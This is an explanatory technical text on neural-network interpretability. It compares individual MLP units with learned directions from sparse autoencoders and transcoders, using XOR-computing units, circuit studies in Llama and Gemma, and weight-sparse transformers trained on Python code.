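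La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, devised a search that is certain to find the best formula built one concept at a time. They found that when concepts overlap, 10% to 40% of the formulas from the usual search are not the best available. The guarantee covers only formulas built this way, so it doesn't help with XOR.

The search would return "A or B" instead, and the score might not reveal the error. Suppose A occurs alone in 10% of the inputs, B alone in another 10%, and both together in 1%. For a unit that computes A XOR B exactly, the description "A or B" has an IoU of 20/21, or 0.95. If A and B occurred together in 10% of the inputs, the IoU would drop to 0.67, still far above the scores of real units.

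A list of top examples can mislead in other ways, depending on how the unit computes XOR. The table shows three units from the earlier section on computing XOR and a ReLU unit that just adds its inputs.

| Unit | Neither | A only | B only | Both | What the top examples contain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a − b)² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A or B, never both |
| SiLU(a − b)·(a − b) | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | only A without B |
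| SiLU(−1.278a − 1.278b) | 0 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.18 | neither A nor B |
| ReLU(a + b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | both A and B |

The important fact about the squared unit is that inputs with both features are missing from its top examples, which is easy to overlook. If one in 21 inputs with either feature has both, a random sample of 20 such inputs has a 38% chance of including none with both, so their absence from a list of 20 top examples would prove little. The gated unit's strongest activations suggest that it detects A, and examples from the middle of its range are needed to reveal B. The third unit's XOR cases are at the negative end of its range, so only a description that covers both signs could capture them.

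A suspected interaction between two features is simple to test. The researcher collects or writes inputs with both features, only the first, only the second, and neither, then computes the interaction c from the four average activations. For the squared unit, c is −2. Testing every pair of known features for every unit would be impractical, so the researcher needs some hint about which pairs to test, such as the unit's input weights.

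## Units and learned directions as parts of an explanation

The oldest way to find out what a unit's activity does is to ablate the unit. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues ablated units in image classifiers and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity, which is high if the unit responds much more to one class of image than to the others. The selective units, which are the easiest to describe, were no more important than the rest.

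The test was crude, though many people took its result as a warning against studying units that are easy to describe. Suppose a classifier distinguishes 1,000 equally common classes and needs one particular unit to recognise one of them. Removing that unit lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Removing one unit at a time also shows little when many units serve the same function, as in the layer where each pair of features had about 25 units. Researchers now usually start from one behaviour and look for a circuit that accounts for it. They disagree about whether the circuit's parts should be units or learned directions.

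### The case for learned directions

People who favour learned directions argue from superposition. If a feature's direction runs across hundreds of units, and each of those units also serves many other features, a circuit described in units needs hundreds of them to represent that one feature, and none of them has a good description. A computation that is simple in terms of features might then look hopelessly complicated in terms of units. They therefore propose a new set of axes, ideally one per feature.

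An SAE supplies such axes, its learned directions d₁, d₂ and so on. Its version of an activation vector x is

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

In the classical version, training minimises |x − x̂|² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|). The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second keeps most of the z's at zero.

A transcoder is similar to an SAE but better suited to analyzing circuits. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image generator, explains that an SAE reconstructs an MLP block's output from that same output, while a transcoder predicts the output from the block's input. An SAE therefore leaves the MLP block in place, and the influence of a direction before the block on a direction after it still passes through thousands of units. A transcoder replaces the block with elements that each have input weights and an output vector, as a unit does, so the direct influence of one element on a later one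 is simple to calculate from their weights. In all six comparisons in *DifFRACT*, transcoders were as accurate as SAEs or slightly better for the same number of active directions.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a variant of the transcoder to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found learned directions for "Texas" and "say a capital", among others. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported that transcoders were better than units at reproducing the output of MLP blocks and preserving the model's predictions.

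### The case for units

Units are the network's own parts, so a circuit of units runs inside the original network with no reconstruction error, and nobody has to train a second network to find it. On a standard test, Arora and colleagues found circuits of units as small as circuits of SAE directions, which few people expected.

The test is subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The sentences follow four templates, and each has a partner in which the subject has the other number. For each template, Arora's team used 300 pairs to choose a circuit and 40 others to test it. Let m be the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form. Then

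faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_full comes from the intact model, m_circuit from a run with every unit outside the circuit fixed at its average activation, and m_none from a run with all units fixed. If these values are 4, 3.6 and 0, faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula for the opposite run, in which the circuit's units are fixed and all the others work normally. Despite the name, its ideal value is 0, which means that the rest of the network can't do the task without the circuit.

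Earlier comparisons often treated the entries of an MLP block's output as the "neurons", although that output has no privileged basis. Using the units themselves, just before the block's last weight matrix (the down projection), made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The choice of circuit also depends on how researchers estimate each unit's importance. They estimate it because ablating hundreds of thousands of units one by one would take too long. A quick estimate multiplies the change in a unit's activation between the two partner sentences by the slope of m with respect to that activation. This can be wrong when the slope changes between the two activations. If m = ReLU(a − 1) and a rises from 0 to 3, then m rises by 2, but the slope at a = 3 is 1, so the estimate is 3. Integrated gradients averages the slope at several points between the two activations. With the ten points that Arora's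 team used, the estimate here is 2.1.

Integrated gradients needs a separate backward pass for each point and can be noisy in deep networks. The second method, RelP, needs only one pass. It treats the attention weights, the rescaling of the residual stream and the factor σ(u) inside SiLU as constants, fixed at their values for the current input. A gated unit's activation SiLU(u)·v then becomes s·u·v, where s is the fixed value of σ(u). Multiplying each input by its slope gives s·u·v for both u and v, which adds up to twice the activation, so RelP halves each one. Without this correction, the credit would double at every gated layer. The approximations serve only to choose the circuit, and the faithfulness tests use the original model.

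With integrated gradients, circuits made of units still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE directions. RelP removed this difference, and about 200 units gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP units, and the count of 200 includes a unit twice if it is used at two positions in the sentence. The SAE circuits could include the reconstruction error as an extra part, so the comparison did not put the SAEs at a disadvantage. Units also performed nearly as well as SAE directions in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

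A circuit of 200 units is small but not yet readable. When Arora and colleagues selected connections between units as well, they needed about 100,000 to reach just over 80% faithfulness. The circuit contains only MLP units, so it doesn't explain how attention carries the subject's number to the verb. The automatic descriptions vary in quality. One unit that responds to plural nouns in several languages had the description "words indicating qualities or categories". The task is also narrow, a choice between two verb forms in sentences built from templates.

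### Capitals and sums

Arora's team repeated the Dallas question, which takes more steps, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They kept the units whose estimated contribution was at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely next tokens, excluding 12 that were active on almost everything, which left 257. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey's team had found the same categories with learned directions in a different model.

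The researchers then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" units made the model name the capitals of other states. In a wider test, changing a single "say a capital" unit switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions.

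These interventions are good evidence that some units do what their descriptions suggest. They are weaker evidence that anyone understands the whole circuit, because the other 234 units have no stated role and the researchers chose a separate factor for each group.

In addition problems, by contrast, the descriptions were often useless even though the units had clear roles. The team gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each last digit, they found at least one unit whose estimated contribution to the answer almost perfectly separated sums ending in that digit from the rest. The unit for sums ending in 1 had a description about the word "and" before lists. The unit for sums ending in 7 had a more helpful one, about years such as 2017. Both descriptions came from ordinary text and may well be accurate there, but neither would lead a reader to expect a role in addition.

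In a trained language model, one unit in layer 21 contributes an XOR to the output. A sum is odd when exactly one of the two numbers is odd, so "the sum is odd" is the XOR of "the first number is odd" and "the second number is odd". The unit's contribution distinguished odd sums from even ones: for a random odd sum and a random even sum, the two scores were in the expected order at least 80% of the time. This doesn't show that the unit computes the XOR itself, since earlier layers may have done most of the computation.

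### Faults of learned directions

The SAE objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active directions, which is not quite the same as finding the network's features. One consequence is splitting, where a larger SAE replaces one direction with several narrower ones. In 2023, Bricken's team compared SAEs of different sizes and saw one direction for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) become three. They regarded the sizes as different resolutions for looking at the same object. This view is fair if the narrower directions fit inside the broader one, but it means that we can't use an SAE to determine how many features a network has.

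Absorption is harder to defend. Suppose a network represents the word "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for "short" itself. An SAE that learns both directions reconstructs the word exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. If it instead learns a single direction for "short" halfway between them, the reconstruction is still exact, but the penalty is only 1.41λ. The "starts with S" direction must then be inactive on "short". A reader who checked only that direction's strongest activations would miss the exception.

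SAEs also leave part of the activation unexplained. One of the better SAEs trained in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 85% of the variance. The network may use the missing 15%, and the errors can add up if SAEs or transcoders replace every layer. Users of SAEs often include the error as a separate part of the circuit, which keeps the circuit faithful and shows how much it depends on the error, but the error itself has no description.

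Korznikov and colleagues question more generally whether good scores show that an SAE has found anything. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth design, which allows a fixed number of active directions per input, recovered 43%. It recovered nearly all the features when they were equally common, so the failure depends partly on the design.

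They then trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B while restricting what they could learn. In the mildest version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1.) These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for normal SAEs. A language model that read descriptions of their directions predicted when the directions were active with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for normal SAEs. The restricted SAEs were also as good as normal ones at editing one fact about a city, such as its country, while leaving other facts alone.

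Calling these directions "nearly random" slightly overstates their randomness. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the restricted SAEs could still learn directions much closer to features than chance would produce.

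SAEs with completely fixed random directions are a cleaner test. They did clearly worse on some measures, explaining only 58% of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on the editing test, where normal SAEs scored about 0.73. But in one comparison they matched normal SAEs at detecting a concept, such as the language of a text, with a single direction. With 73,728 directions to choose from, some will correlate with a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs. This seems right, since the experiments show that several popular scores are weak evidence for learned features but don't show that normal SAEs learn none.

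### Training networks to have readable units

Researchers studying an ordinary network have to work with whatever units training produced. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the training instead. They trained small transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The share of nonzero weights fell gradually during training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A unit with so few connections can't easily help store many features.

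The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that still performed well when every other part was fixed at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit's parts severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

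The circuit for closing strings can be explained in a few sentences in terms of individual units. It has 12 parts and 9 connections, where a part may be an MLP unit, an entry of the residual stream or one channel of an attention head. In the first step, one MLP unit is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

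Another circuit determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long nested lists, because the extra text dilutes the average. The model did fail, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This correct prediction puts the account at the highest level of Shi and colleagues' scale.

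The success is limited to simple cases. The team chose three tasks for close study because their circuits looked simple, and spent about a day of work on each. Even so, the short account of the bracket circuit leaves out 48 MLP units. Some parts of the circuits also respond to unrelated things in other code, and the circuits for harder tasks still spread concepts over several parts.

The method also makes models much less capable. In a model of fixed size, sparser weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider improved both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, and they don't expect the method ever to produce leading models.

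Researchers have tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. If this worked at scale, the sparse model could serve as a readable guide to the ordinary one, but it would be a substitute with its own errors, much like a transcoder.

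### What divides the two sides

Learned directions and units differ less in practice than the debate suggests. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many directions in 13 published transcoders are copies of single units. They counted a direction as a copy if its input weights and output vector both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same unit. In late layers of Gemma models, copies made up 6% to 37% of the learned directions, depending on model size, but accounted for 58% to 83% of the activity.

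The copies are also the most reproducible part of a transcoder. When the two researchers trained transcoders twice from different random starting points, about 30% of the directions in a dictionary of 32,000 appeared in both runs, and most of these were copies of units. In a dictionary of a million, about 2% appeared in both runs. About half of those shared directions were not copies, so transcoders seem to find some stable structure that single units don't capture.

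Whether units or transcoders are more faithful to the original model depends on the measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active units in an MLP block. At first this did worse than a transcoder on both of Ameisen's measures, as Ameisen's team had reported. After Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a single linear correction to the block's output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with a transcoder, although the block's output was still less accurate. Part of what a transcoder reconstructs may therefore have little effect on the model's behaviour. However, units with a trained correction are no longer purely the network's own parts, and some of the transcoders did better than the units on another measure, for whole circuits.

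Units are about as readable as transcoder directions at their strongest activations, but clearly less coherent over the whole range. The difference is greatest for narrow features. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs and found the best unit and the best transcoder direction for each. The direction's strongest example contained the right pair 75.6% of the time, while the unit's almost never did. This matches the earlier finding that several units together represent pairs such as "social security". Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic units for the colour red, while the transcoder had clean "red" directions that each combined two to four units.

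Learned directions take more computation to obtain than individual units. In the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues, training each SAE took about 12 hours on one high-end processor, and that covered only a single layer of a small model. A large model has many layers. RelP needs no such training, though someone still has to describe the units it selects. Weight-sparse training takes by far the most computation, because the model itself has to be trained with sparse weights.

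Neither units nor learned directions have been used to explain much of what language models do. The best evidence for units comes from verb agreement, state capitals, arithmetic and small models of Python code. In the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, copies of units were common only in the second half of the network, so units may be a worse choice for the early layers. Transcoders have been used to explain a wider range of behaviours, but they replace only the MLP blocks, so attention has to be explained separately.

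The choice between units and directions matters most clearly for word pairs. Transcoders often have a direction for a pair when no single unit does, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features. The intervention that tests whether a network uses an XOR would also help here, with the pair's direction replacing the XOR direction. If the output changed as predicted, a list of separate unit descriptions would have missed something the network uses.
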